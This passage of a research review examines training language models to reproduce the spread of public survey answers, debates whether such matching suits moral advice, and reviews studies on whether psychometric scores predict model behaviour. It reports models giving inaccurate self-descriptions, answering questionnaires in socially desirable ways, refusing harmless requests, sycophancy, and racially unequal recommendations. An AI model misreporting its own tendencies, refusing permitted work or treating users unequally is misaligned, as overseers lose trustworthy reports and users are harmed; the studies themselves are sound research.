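|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 | 0.106 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 | 0.102 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.153 | 0.096 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 | 0.094 |

Training cut the distance by 32 to 40 percent. A fresh sample of the human respondents would score about 0.031 from sampling error alone, and the best model's distance was still three times that. The trained models also did well on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. They scored between 0.096 and 0.121, compared with 0.208 for guessing every answer with equal probability.

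A model could match every group's answers better just by learning what Americans in general think. To check for this, Suh and colleagues told the model to answer as people with one level of education and compared its answers with those of people at other levels. Real groups disagree more the further apart they are in education. The untrained model didn't reproduce this pattern, but the trained model did, even though its training included only two of the six levels. This is good evidence that it learned something about how the groups differ.

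The training target mattered more than the size of the model. When the researchers trained Llama-2-7B on only the most common answer in each group, its distance was 0.163, barely better than without training. Training on the full spread reduced the distance to 0.106, and using a model ten times larger reduced it only slightly further, to 0.094. The value-survey experiments in the previous section trained models to give one digit per statement, so they would have the same problem if the aim were to represent a population.

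### How much of the improvement is lower confidence

Jo's experiment was much smaller. He trained the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on 70 percent of 1,506 Pew questions, and the average distance on unseen questions fell from 0.22 to 0.13.

But a model that is too sure of its answers can improve just by becoming less sure. Jo tested this by changing the untrained model's temperature, a setting that controls how evenly it spreads probability over the options without changing their order. The best single temperature for all questions reduced the distance to 0.17. More than half of the improvement was therefore possible without teaching the model what people think about particular issues.

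This also complicates the evidence that training spreads to other topics. Jo trained separate copies on eight topics, including religion, gender and politics, and tested each copy on the others. Nearly every combination improved. The largest gains included those on trust in institutions after training on politics or COVID-19, which Jo explains by the links between these topics. This is plausible for the largest gains, but lower confidence alone could have produced many of the smaller ones. A developer who trained on the MFQ's care items and saw the authority items improve would need to compare the result with the effect of changing the temperature alone.

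In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) corrected models' answers without changing the models' weights. They fitted a regression that takes the share a model gives to an option and predicts the share of people who choose it. If models tend to put 60 percent on options that 25 percent of people choose, the regression lowers such figures. Across 15 models and three surveys, this raised agreement with the human answers by an average of about 16 points on a 0-to-100 scale.

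One to ten human answer distributions were usually enough to fit the regression. Since so few examples can't contain much information about public opinion, the regression was probably learning mainly how overconfident the model was. The World Values Survey results also suggest this. The main table gives 15 corrected scores for prompts that don't mention a group (five models, each questioned in three ways), and nine of them are exactly 80.3. Different models would get identical scores if the regression had stopped using their answers and was giving every option an equal share.

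The correction also increased agreement with some groups and reduced it with others. Average agreement rose from 69.7 to 81.1 for people in Central Africa but fell from 85.6 to 82.6 for Australians and New Zealanders.

Kambhatla and colleagues also found that models do better when asked to state the percentages than when asked repeatedly for a single answer. Before correction, stated percentages scored 80 on average and repeated single answers scored 64. A model can therefore describe a population's disagreements fairly well without reproducing them in its own answers.

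### Learning from small groups

Some groups in a survey contain very few respondents. If only twelve people in a sample are young, rural and religious, their answers will be a noisy estimate of what such people think in general, and a model trained to match those answers will learn the noise.

In *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, Huang, Li and Shao (2025) compared trained models with their own training data. They took a small sample from each of five large surveys from Europe, China and the rest of the world, and treated the full survey as the truth. The small samples had an average Wasserstein distance of 0.135 from the truth. Ordinary fine-tuning on those samples gave distances of 0.121 with Qwen3-4B and 0.119 with Qwen3-32B, but 0.139 with Llama 3 8B, worse than using the samples directly.

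Their own method adds a second stage after ordinary fine-tuning. It estimates how answers shift when one background characteristic changes, for example from urban to rural, using all pairs of groups that differ only in that characteristic. It then trains the model so that its answers for small groups follow these pooled shifts. The distances fell to between 0.103 and 0.113, and the researchers estimate that the method needs 53 to 69 percent less survey data to reach the same accuracy.

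The theory behind the method assumes that each characteristic has the same effect regardless of a person's other characteristics. The researchers acknowledge that real characteristics are often correlated, but the method still worked well on their surveys. Moral data could be a harder test of the assumption. If being religious raises concern for purity a lot among conservatives but only a little among liberals, a pooled shift would overstate that concern among religious liberals and understate it among religious conservatives.

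### Matching every question but no real group

All of these methods treat each question separately. Suppose a questionnaire has one agree-or-disagree item about authority and another about purity, and half the population agrees with both while the other half disagrees with both. A model could agree with only the authority item in half of its runs and only the purity item in the rest. It would match the 50 percent agreement on each item, but none of its simulated respondents would answer like anyone in the population.

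A model trained one item at a time is more likely to answer the two items independently, so that each of the four combinations appears in a quarter of its runs, which is also wrong. Among the Norwegians whose answers Andersen and Dichas used, loyalty, authority and purity correlate with one another at 0.64 to 0.67, and care correlates with fairness at 0.61. Correlations between the two groups of foundations are only 0.08 to 0.37. Independent answers would lose this pattern, which is part of the evidence for distinguishing individualizing from binding foundations.

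Independent answers would also make the simulated people too similar in their overall scores. Cronbach's alpha, the measure of consistency introduced at the start, shows by how much. For a scale with k items, it is:

α = k ÷ (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances ÷ variance of the total score)

With six items and an alpha of 0.72, which is within the range reported for the MFQ, the item variances add up to 40 percent of the variance of the total score. If the model's answers to different items were independent, the variance of its total score would equal that sum, so the standard deviation would be 63 percent of the human one. The model would match how often people give each answer on every item, but it would produce far too few simulated respondents who care a great deal about authority or hardly at all.

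A later paper, *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (Huang, Li and Shao, 2026), found this problem in practice. One of its tests used a 21-item survey of Schwartz's values. The table shows how far Qwen3.5-9B was from real respondents in countries left out of training. Zero would be a perfect match in every column.

| Method | Answers to single items | Cronbach's alpha | Combinations of answers |
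|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.084 | 0.625 | 0.175 |
| Training on single items | 0.014 | 0.493 | 0.039 |
| Training on items in sequence | 0.045 | 0.089 | 0.049 |
| Combined method | 0.014 | 0.028 | 0.009 |

When trained on single items, the model closely matched the item answers, but its alphas differed from the human alphas by an average of 0.493, a large error for a coefficient that normally lies between 0 and 1. Showing the model its earlier answers before each new question removed most of this error but made the single-item answers less accurate.

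The combined method uses two models. One learns how often people give each answer, and the other learns to fill in whole questionnaires, with the questions in random order. The second model produces 16 candidate questionnaires for each simulated person. The researchers then weight the questionnaires so that the weighted answers to every item match the first model's predictions, and sample from the weighted pool. They never edit individual answers, so each questionnaire stays intact. The method produces a set of simulated respondents rather than one retrained model that a developer could put into a chatbot.

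*Prompts to Proxies* (Wang, Khoo and Wang, 2025) also weights whole respondents, but without any training. The researchers prompt a model to play many different people and choose weights so that the combined answers match a survey's published totals. This cost about 80 cents per survey for 14 Pew surveys. They fit the weights only to the totals for each question, so whether the combinations of answers are realistic depends on how well the model plays each person.

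Better answers to single questions can come with a worse match to the human correlations between questions. Williams and colleagues compared Phi-3 with personas to OpinionGPT, a set of versions of the same model fine-tuned on Reddit posts from different groups. OpinionGPT matched the spread of answers better for most groups, but its correlations between questions matched the human pattern less well, scoring 0.090 compared with 0.158 for the personas and 0.999 for two halves of the human sample. Both methods did very badly, though the test is coarse because it uses correlations between the averages of ten groups, not between individuals.

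Simulated answers can also be too consistent. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) describes an earlier study of simulated philosophers whose answers correlated too strongly across questions, a problem that further training only partly corrected. It also reports that the best language models in Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) did no better than a Gaussian copula, a purely statistical method that copies the item answers and correlations from human data to generate artificial respondents. Any claim that a model reproduces a population should include a comparison with such a copula.

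### What would carry over to moral tests

No published study appears to have trained a model on the spread of people's MFQ answers. The methods would carry over easily, because the MFQ uses ordered rating scales like those in opinion surveys. The amount of data needed also looks manageable. Huang and colleagues trained on only 1,000 respondents and reduced the average error in alpha on the values survey to 0.066, compared with 0.406 for training on single items. The Norwegian MFQ data cover slightly more people, at 1,282.

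The small number of questions is a bigger obstacle. Suh and colleagues trained on thousands of questions, while the MFQ-30 has only 30 scored items. A model could memorise 30 sets of percentages without learning how people who care about loyalty or purity would answer anything else. Developers could test for this with the MFQ-2, whose items are new, but they would need human answers to it from the same population.

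The DIT would be even harder. Respondents rank four of twelve considerations, so each dilemma has 12 × 11 × 10 × 9 = 11,880 possible rankings, most of which would not appear in a sample of a thousand people. Matching each rank separately wouldn't work either, since the model could put the same consideration first and second. It would have to choose one rank at a time, basing each choice on the earlier ones, much as in the sequential training on the values survey.

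Training a model to match survey answers can also damage its other abilities. After the opinion training, Jo's model became less accurate and less certain on most subjects in MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test. Jo suspects that training on answer letters confused the model about letters in general. The drop in accuracy means the training must also have changed which letters the model preferred, because spreading probability more evenly would have left the most likely letter unchanged.

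Jo trained another copy on *Family Feud*, a game show in which contestants guess how 100 people answered prompts such as "Besides books, name something people read." This copy's MMLU score improved, but it cut off about a third of its stories early and told jokes without their punchlines. Its training answers were only a few words long, so it had probably learned to stop too soon. If so, a developer could reduce the problem by mixing in longer answers.

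Jo asked the original model and the opinion-trained model eight open questions, including what they thought of the death penalty and universal healthcare. He asked each question 100 times and found no noticeable difference between the models' written replies. This was an informal comparison using one very small model, but it suggests that a model could learn to match a population's ratings without changing how it answers users.

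## Whether a population's answers are the right target

Even if developers solved these technical problems and could train a chatbot whose answers to moral questions varied exactly as the public's do, they would still need a reason to want one. Copying public opinion is useful for predicting survey results, but it is an odd way to advise someone with a moral problem.

### The case for matching

Matching a population appeals to developers mainly because they don't have to rank moral views themselves. They can say that the public supplied the answers, instead of having to defend a target profile they picked. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, explain that developers can't justify building in a set of moral rules by showing that they are correct, because reasonable people disagree deeply and nobody can prove who is right. Supporters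 of democratic approaches hope to provide a justification by giving the people affected a say.

Matching also keeps minority views in proportion. If 10 percent of people hold a view, a matched model gives it in about 10 percent of its answers, whereas a model trained on the most common answer to each question never gives any other.

Finally, Wang and colleagues stress that they can check a model's answers against survey data from a documented population. Researchers have no comparable way to check whether a model's moral views are correct.

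### One request, three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) treats matching a population's answers as one of three ways for a model to be pluralistic, meaning able to represent people's different values and perspectives. It calls the three Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism. "Overton" comes from the Overton window, the range of views the public considers acceptable at a given time.

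Suppose a user asks whether to report their brother, who has broken into a neighbour's house and stolen her jewellery. In an invented survey about this case, 55 percent of people say not to report him, 35 percent say to report him, and 10 percent say to give him a week to return the jewellery and confess.

| Kind of pluralism | What the model does | What it would tell the user |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents all the reasonable answers | Some people would report him for the neighbour's sake, some would protect a brother, and some would give him a week to confess |
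| Steerable | Answers from a perspective that someone specifies | "Stand by him" if the user asks for advice based on family loyalty, "report him" if she asks for advice based on respect for the law |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population does | "Don't report him" in 55 of 100 conversations, "report him" in 35 and "give him a week" in 10 |

Overton pluralism, in which a model presents the range of reasonable answers, depends on what counts as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues include answers supported by suggestive but inconclusive evidence, and answers that a significant part of the population would agree with. Developers can add further limits, for example on safety. If they count too many answers as reasonable, the model may present a fringe view as a serious rival to a well-supported one.

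Steering a model requires someone to decide which perspectives are acceptable. It can also confirm what a user already believes, for example that she should keep quiet. A moral profile that users set themselves can do the same.

Researchers can check Overton answers against data, as they can with matching. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a review of the field, describes two measures for this. Coverage is the share of people's views that the model presents, and validity is the share of the views it presents that people hold. If the model told the user about reporting and not reporting but replaced the third view with the claim that theft is harmless, it would score two thirds on both measures.

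### Advice by lottery

With the matched model, two users in identical situations would get different advice by chance 56.5 percent of the time (1 − 0.55² − 0.35² − 0.10²). A user who hoped to hear "don't report him" could also keep asking, and would have a 91 percent chance of hearing it at least once in three tries.

Each user would see only one of the answers, so only someone who compared many conversations would notice the disagreement. If the model told a woman to report her brother, she wouldn't learn that most respondents disagreed. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) similarly argues that pluralism requires that people can see real conflicts of values while they deliberate, and that no spread of outputs guarantees this.

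Choosing at random can be reasonable when a family has to make one decision together and can't agree, because drawing lots gives every member an equal chance of deciding. But the survey's respondents and this user aren't making a decision together. He is her brother, and the neighbour has a much better claim to a share in her choice than the respondents, who have none.

A simple fix is for the model to state the percentages instead of varying its answers to match them. Sorensen and colleagues suggest something similar for Overton answers, which could show how much support each view has. Models also seem to be better at stating percentages than at matching them, as the previous section described. Every user would get the same information, but would still have to decide how much other people's opinions should count.

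### From what people think to what is right

Even if most people wouldn't report a brother, it doesn't follow that the user shouldn't. To draw that conclusion, a developer needs an extra premise, for example that popular moral answers are more likely to be correct.

The best-known argument for that premise is Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each voter independently has a 60 percent chance of choosing the correct one. The majority is then correct about 65 percent of the time with three voters and about 98 percent with 101, and the probability approaches 100 percent as the number of voters grows.

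Steingrüber and Baum point out that real voters rarely meet these conditions. People influence one another, and on some questions they may do worse than chance, in which case adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Some versions of the theorem have weaker conditions, but someone would still have to show that these hold for moral questions. Moral experts could also vote among themselves and claim the same benefit. Finally, the theorem assumes that moral questions have correct answers, and uncertainty about this is part of what motivates democratic approaches.

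Matching the spread of answers has a more basic problem, because the theorem supports only the majority's answer. A model that samples from the 101 voters' answers will be correct only about 60 percent of the time, and adding more voters won't raise that figure. If public opinion is good evidence about right and wrong, developers should train the model to give the answer it favours.

A percentage also leaves out how much is at stake. Steingrüber and Baum discuss "maximise expected choiceworthiness", a rule that the philosophers MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend for people who are unsure which moral theory is correct. Suppose a developer is 60 percent confident in a theory on which reporting the brother is slightly better than not reporting him (+1), and 40 percent confident in one on which it is a grave betrayal (−5). The expected value of reporting is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−5) = −1.4, so the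 rule favours not reporting, even though the developer considers the theory that favours reporting more likely to be true. Applying the rule requires a common scale for the two theories, which is hard to justify, but it gives every user in the same situation the same answer.

### When many people hold an unjust view

Some common views are unjust, and a matched model would repeat them. Suppose the brother has hit his wife. In another invented survey, 60 percent of respondents say to report him, 25 percent say to make him get help, and 15 percent say that what happens in a marriage is nobody else's business. The matched model would give that last answer to about one user in seven.

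The problem extends beyond individual bad answers to the overall distribution of opinion. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) warns that inequality shapes this distribution, so a model that copies it may also copy existing biases and exclusions.

Sorensen and colleagues suggest that developers could match a population's answers after excluding the unreasonable ones. If a developer removes the answer about marriage and rescales the other two, the model will say "report him" 71 percent of the time and "make him get help" 29 percent of the time. This is clearly better advice, but it no longer matches the population, and the developer has still had to judge a moral view.

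Defenders of matching a population's answers can reply that excluding a few terrible answers takes much less moral judgment than ranking the rest. This is a good reply as long as the list of excluded answers stays short and public. Wu and Bodhwani recommend that researchers report what they exclude, who made the rule, and whether it excludes some groups' answers more than others'.

### Which people, how weighted, and when

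A chatbot with users around the world has no obvious population to match. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* lists global users, local communities, experts and marginalised groups as candidates. Even after choosing, a developer has to combine the groups within the population:

P(y | x) = Σ w_g P(y | x, g)

Here P(y | x, g) is the share of group g that gives answer y to question x, and w_g is the group's weight. Suppose 70 percent of people in one country and 30 percent in another would report the brother. If the first country has nine times as many people and the developer weights by population, the target is 66 percent. Equal weights for the two countries give 50 percent. If the developer weights by the model's users, and 80 percent of them live in the second country, the target is 38 percent, which makes not reporting him the majority answer even though no one's answer has changed.

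How developers divide up opinions can matter just as much. Wu and Bodhwani note that if every perspective gets equal weight, splitting one in two increases its influence. With three perspectives on the burglary, reporting gets a third of the weight. If the developer splits it into reporting for the neighbour's sake and reporting out of respect for the law, the two together get half.

A model can also match the population as a whole while being seriously wrong about the groups within it. In an example from the same review, one group chooses option A 80 percent of the time, another group of equal size chooses it 20 percent of the time, and the model reverses the two rates. Both the people and the model choose A half the time overall, but the model is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group.

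The data will also often come from an online panel. If too few older people sign up, researchers can give extra weight to those who did, but this works only if they think like the older people who didn't. Weighting can't recover the views of people the panel never reaches. Even a perfect sample goes out of date as events change people's opinions, and a model trained on a 2021 survey will keep giving 2021 answers until someone retrains it.

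The strongest reply is that models already copy somebody's opinions. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback moved models towards the opinions of liberal, richer and more educated people and away from those of older and religious people. Wang and colleagues add that the groups behind ordinary training data are often undocumented. A developer who names a population, its weights and a date at least gives critics something specific to object to. This is a good argument for documenting the target, but it doesn't show that the documented population has the authority to decide what the model tells its users.

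### What respondents were asked

Survey answers look even less authoritative when the same people can give different answers depending on the question. *Punish or Protect* (2019), by Weidman, Sowden and colleagues, examines cases much like the brother's. Across ten studies with 2,847 participants, people consistently expected to protect someone close to them who had done something wrong, especially if it was serious. The tendency appeared whatever their politics or moral foundations, so switching to a more liberal or more conservative population probably wouldn't remove it.

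But these participants were predicting their own behaviour. *What we would (but shouldn't) do for those we love* (2021) examines whether people also think it is right to treat close others differently, and its title suggests that many don't. In three studies reported in *In a moral dilemma, choose the one you love* (2017), however, participants judging other people's choices rated those who acted impartially as less moral than those who favoured people close to them.

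Small changes in wording also affect people's answers. According to *when push comes shove loyalty trumps justice*, an SPSP article by researchers in this area, people were more likely to tell the truth about a friend's crime when they thought about the situation using their own name instead of "I". People may also mispredict their own behavior. Warren, a psychology journalist, notes that the researchers suspect participants in *Punish or Protect* underestimated how willing they would be to lie to the police.

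A developer could therefore get several different targets from one population. Asking what people would do might produce a model that advises silence, while asking what people should do might produce one that advises going to the police. "Should" is the better question for advice, but respondents who give their opinion about a case haven't agreed that a company may use that opinion to advise strangers. Someone who would protect her own brother may not want a chatbot telling other people to protect theirs.

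### Choosing one answer for many people

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, offers ways to use public input without advising people at random. Sorensen and colleagues describe a "jury" approach, in which developers choose a group of people, estimate how each would rate a possible answer, and train the model to maximise a combined score. One family of scores is:

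W = ((1/n) Σ uᵢ^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

Here n is the number of jurors, uᵢ is juror i's rating, and α controls how much extra weight goes to the least satisfied jurors. When α is 0, W is the average rating. As α grows, W approaches the lowest rating. (When α is exactly 1, the geometric mean takes the formula's place.) Suppose three jurors rate two answers to the question about the burglary:

| Answer | Ratings | W at α = 0 | W at α = 1 | Lowest rating |
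|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report him now | 9, 9, 1 | 6.3 | 4.3 | 1 |
| Give him a week to confess | 6, 6, 5 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5 |

Reporting him now ranks first by the average, while giving him a week ranks first by the other two scores. Only 10 percent of people in the invented survey chose to give him a week, so a model matched to the survey would give that answer to one user in ten. A jury could choose it for everyone because nobody strongly objects to it.

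The developer still has to pick the jurors and the value of α, which is a moral choice about how much to protect people in the minority. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that majority rules can let the majority tyrannise everyone else, that averages can give fanatics too much influence, and that one person's 9 may not mean the same as another's.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) proposes a different rule for political questions. A view counts as a "side" if enough people hold it, and the best response gets equal approval from all sides, at the highest level possible. Approval correlated with trust in the model and willingness to use it again. One objection, acknowledged in the paper, is that treating the sides equally can preserve the status quo where one group oppresses another.

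Deliberation goes further than either rule because it lets people hear one another's reasons and change their minds before anyone counts their views. The Collective Constitutional AI project used public deliberation to write principles for a model. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) describes an AI mediator that drafts a statement for a group and revises it in response to each member's criticisms, which could make deliberation practical for large groups. The result is one statement that many people helped write, rather than a model that gives varied answers.

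These procedures face a problem that Steingrüber and Baum call bootstrapping. Any democratic procedure relies on moral assumptions, such as the idea that every vote should count equally, and people who reject those assumptions can reject the result. Agreement may also be too general to be useful. Everyone might accept that the user should consider both her brother and the neighbour, but that wouldn't settle whether she should call the police.

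Steingrüber and Baum suspect that neither experts nor the public should decide alone, and suggest combining them. They also want users to have a choice of differently aligned systems. For example, an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat doesn't coerce a user who can easily use another assistant or go to the shop. Much of the variety would then come from having several models, each of which could give consistent advice.

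### Where matching fits

None of these objections applies to matching when the task is to describe or predict opinion. Jo gives the example of a voter who wants to know how Californians are likely to vote on a ballot measure. Sorensen and colleagues mention testing a survey before giving it to people and simulating how a population behaves. In these cases an unjust or mistaken view belongs in the output if people hold it, and the user or researcher has already specified the population. Training on the spread of MFQ answers would likewise make sense for predicting how people in a country would fill in the questionnaire.

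Advice is different because the user wants help with her own decision. Overton pluralism better suits the question of whether to report her brother, perhaps with a recommendation if one answer has much stronger reasons behind it. Matching a population's answers is even harder to defend when a model can act. An AI agent with access to the user's email and a 35 percent chance of reporting her brother would sometimes send the police a message that she could not take back.

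Wu and Bodhwani's review makes a similar distinction between learning what people believe and deciding how a system should act on those beliefs. A model that estimates public opinion should preserve the spread of answers, while one that helps people deliberate may give neglected arguments extra space. They treat consensus, deliberation and protecting the worst-off group as alternatives to matching the population's answers, each with its own moral priorities.

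Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 29 papers and sorted them by the kind of pluralism studied and the people used as a reference, counting a paper more than once if it covered several combinations. Of the 38 resulting entries, 18 concerned matching, 16 steering and only 4 Overton pluralism. The reviewers caution that these counts describe only their own selection of papers. They also found little evidence that training for any kind of pluralism improves results for real users, and they want studies to measure whether people discover minority views, trust the system and make better decisions.

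## Whether test scores predict what models do

Researchers have compared the test scores of dozens of language models with the advice the models give and the choices they make. Most of the results suggest that the scores are poor predictors of this behavior, although some of the comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem.

### Moral scores and moral advice

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave the 30-item MFQ to 17 models. They also asked the models for advice on 227 dilemmas, each about one of the five foundations. In one, Julia knows about a big event at work and must decide whether to tell colleagues whom her boss deliberately left out. Advice to keep quiet counts as favouring authority. They used GPT-4o to classify whether the advice favoured the foundation, and its labels matched human ones on 88 of 100 answers.

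Models with higher authority scores on the MFQ did not side with bosses like Julia's more often, as they would have if the MFQ described how models behave. Across 16 models (one followed instructions too poorly to include), the rank correlations between MFQ scores and advice were weak or negative for every foundation.

The advice may not have differed enough between models for any questionnaire to predict it. In the purity dilemmas, 14 of the 16 models sided with purity 49 to 57 percent of the time, and a model's figure typically varied by 2 to 5 points between runs. Some dilemmas are also odd examples of their foundation. When a pet dog seriously injures a child, advice to put the dog down counts as care. But one of the MFQ's care items condemns hurting a defenceless animal, so a model that applied it to the dog would get a lower care score for its advice.

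The results for racism are more worrying. Jung and colleagues compared models' scores on a questionnaire about racial attitudes with the neighbourhoods they recommended to Black and white people moving to the same city. Models that scored as less racist tended to show a larger gap in favour of white users. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the gap on an index of neighbourhood prosperity grew steadily with model size, from 0.86 at 7 billion parameters to 3.21 at 72 billion. Differences in what models know may explain part of this, since a model that doesn't know which parts of Chicago are wealthy can't steer anyone towards them. Even so, a developer who picked a model for its good questionnaire score could easily have picked one that treated users less equally.

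The researchers also compared the models' scores on a sexism questionnaire with reference letters the models wrote for men and women, and again found a negative correlation. This result is less reliable because their list of stereotypically feminine words includes "him" and "her" but not "his". Ordinary pronouns in a letter about a woman therefore make the model look more sexist.

Models with higher sexism scores also tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47), as people do. So the answers weren't random, even though they predicted behaviour poorly.

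### Personality tests and matched scenarios

Studies of personality tests have found similar gaps. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 chat models questionnaires on self-regulation and the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They then tested the models on risk-taking, stereotyping, honesty and sycophancy. The sycophancy test, for example, checked whether a model changed its answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagreed. Only about 24 percent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of these, 52 percent ran in the direction expected from research on people, close to the 50 percent that chance would produce.

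A weak link is unsurprising when the traits are broad and the tasks are specific. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) matched the two much more closely by turning questionnaire statements into scenarios. For example, they turned a statement about putting yourself in another person's shoes when you are upset with them into a general recommendation, and then into a set of scenarios in which a user has to choose whether to do that. They tested 25 models on 2,262 such scenarios, covering empathy, assertiveness, impulsiveness and the control of emotions.

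Even with this matching, self-reports predicted the models' recommendations poorly. Models often endorsed thinking before acting and then recommended the impulsive option. This isn't always inconsistent, because someone who generally favours caution can still think a friend should accept a last-minute invitation. But if a general statement allows that many exceptions, training a model to agree with it gives a developer little control over the model's advice.

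### Reversing the answer options

A test score can't predict behavior well if it changes with the test's layout. Jung and colleagues repeated the tests with the answer options in reverse order, which barely affects people's answers. For comparison, they changed only the last punctuation mark in the prompt. The table shows, for five of the 17 models, the share of MFQ answers that stayed the same.

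| Model | Punctuation changed | Options reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 40% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 91% | 45% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 97% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% | 62% |

Llama 3.1 70B had the highest figure for reversed options. Larger models weren't reliably better, as the two Qwen models show. The order of the options explains much of the inconsistency in most of the other models, but little of it in Gemini 2.5 Pro, because that model's answers were unstable even when only the punctuation changed.

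These percentages somewhat exaggerate the problem, since a move from 4 to 5 on the scale counts as a changed answer just as a move from 0 to 5 does. But reversing the scale also made one model likely to fail the attention check on the Norwegian MFQ. A developer who trained a model on a questionnaire with the options always in the same order could reward a preference for certain positions in the list.

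### Whether the answers fit together

Someone who enjoys parties usually also enjoys meeting strangers, but may or may not keep a tidy desk. When many people answer a good questionnaire, their answers about sociability correlate with each other, and so do their answers about tidiness, but the two groups of answers are largely unrelated. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding such groups, called factors. Psychologists take a factor as evidence that one underlying trait influences all the answers in the group, and this is part of their case for giving each group its own score.

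Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, looked for this pattern in three GPT models. They collected 365 sets of answers from people and about 400 from each model on a 60-item personality test and a test of dark traits such as sadistic cruelty. People's answers to the personality test formed roughly the expected groups, though the fit was mediocre. The groups in GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers were mostly arbitrary. In both models, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items, in which agreeing lowers the score, so the models apparently responded more to the direction of the wording than to the trait. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer every time to some items, which made factor analysis impossible.

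The averages alone would have been misleading. GPT-3.5 scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty, but its cruelty scores also rose with its scores for honesty and humility. The correlation was 0.40, compared with −0.33 in people, so its answers probably don't express either trait.

The models in the study are now outdated, and the researchers acknowledge a limitation in its design. They treated each model as a population, but most of the variation came from random sampling at different temperatures. If one person took a test 400 times, the small differences between attempts wouldn't necessarily show how traits vary between people. The missing factors therefore don't prove that a model has no stable tendencies.

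### A questionnaire written for models

Test scores may predict models' behavior poorly because the questions are about human activities, such as going to parties and keeping a desk tidy. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests and adding unwanted disclaimers. He gave each item 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers and looked for patterns across the models.

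This time five clear factors appeared, which Contreras called responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Each half of the data produced almost the same factors. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency, was at least 0.93 for all five, higher than for most human questionnaires.

To see whether test scores predicted what models do, Contreras collected 2,500 replies to 20 open-ended prompts. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the replies, and three language-model judges rated all 2,500. The table shows correlations across the 25 models.

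| Factor | Self-report and human ratings | Human ratings and model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 |

People and model judges agreed fairly well about how the models behaved, but the models' descriptions of themselves bore little relation to either group's ratings. The mismatch was clearest for guardedness, even though raters could tell which models were cautious. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it nearly two standard deviations above average. Self-reports did better on verbosity, but even there they hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12).

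Scores on a questionnaire designed for models therefore still don't reliably predict what the models do. With only 25 models, the estimates for single factors are imprecise, and the true value for verbosity could plausibly be anywhere from −0.18 to 0.70. The average is more precise, with an upper limit of 0.18. The 20 prompts may also have given the models little chance to show some tendencies.

Contreras also found that self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the model judges' ratings, but only at 0.18 with human raters'. This result rests on one borderline test (p = 0.04). If it holds up, a developer who checked a questionnaire only against a model judge could conclude that it worked even though human raters would have disagreed.

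### Socially desirable answers

A model that recognises what each test item measures can answer consistently without having the tendency its answers suggest. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) make the best case that this happens, in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*. They gave eight open models questionnaires on Schwartz's values and the Big Five, then measured the probability each model assigned to five written replies to each of 104 real requests for advice or conversation. In earlier research, 681 people had filled in the same kinds of questionnaire and rated how closely the replies resembled their own thinking. A reply counted as a benevolence reply, for example, if people who cared more about benevolence rated it closer to their own thinking.

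Two versions of the values questionnaire ranked a model's ten values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74. The ranking based on reply probabilities correlated with the questionnaire rankings at only about 0.3. For the Big Five traits, the correlations were 0.77 between questionnaires and 0.11 to 0.26 between questionnaires and replies.

Song and colleagues then asked the models which value or trait each item measured. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models averaged 0.69 to 0.83 for the questionnaires but only 0.09 for the realistic replies. A questionnaire item about having a forgiving nature is fairly obviously about agreeableness, but it's harder to tell which value or trait is measured by a reply about whether to invite a girlfriend to a weekly cinema trip with a friend.

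The researchers also rewrote the questionnaires to hide these clues. For example, "Is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. On the Big Five test, the traits then explained 24 percent of the variation in answers, down from 49 percent. The drop on the values test was smaller and less certain, from 53 to 43 percent. Agreement with the reply probabilities rose on both tests. Much of the models' consistency on the Big Five test therefore came from recognising the traits.

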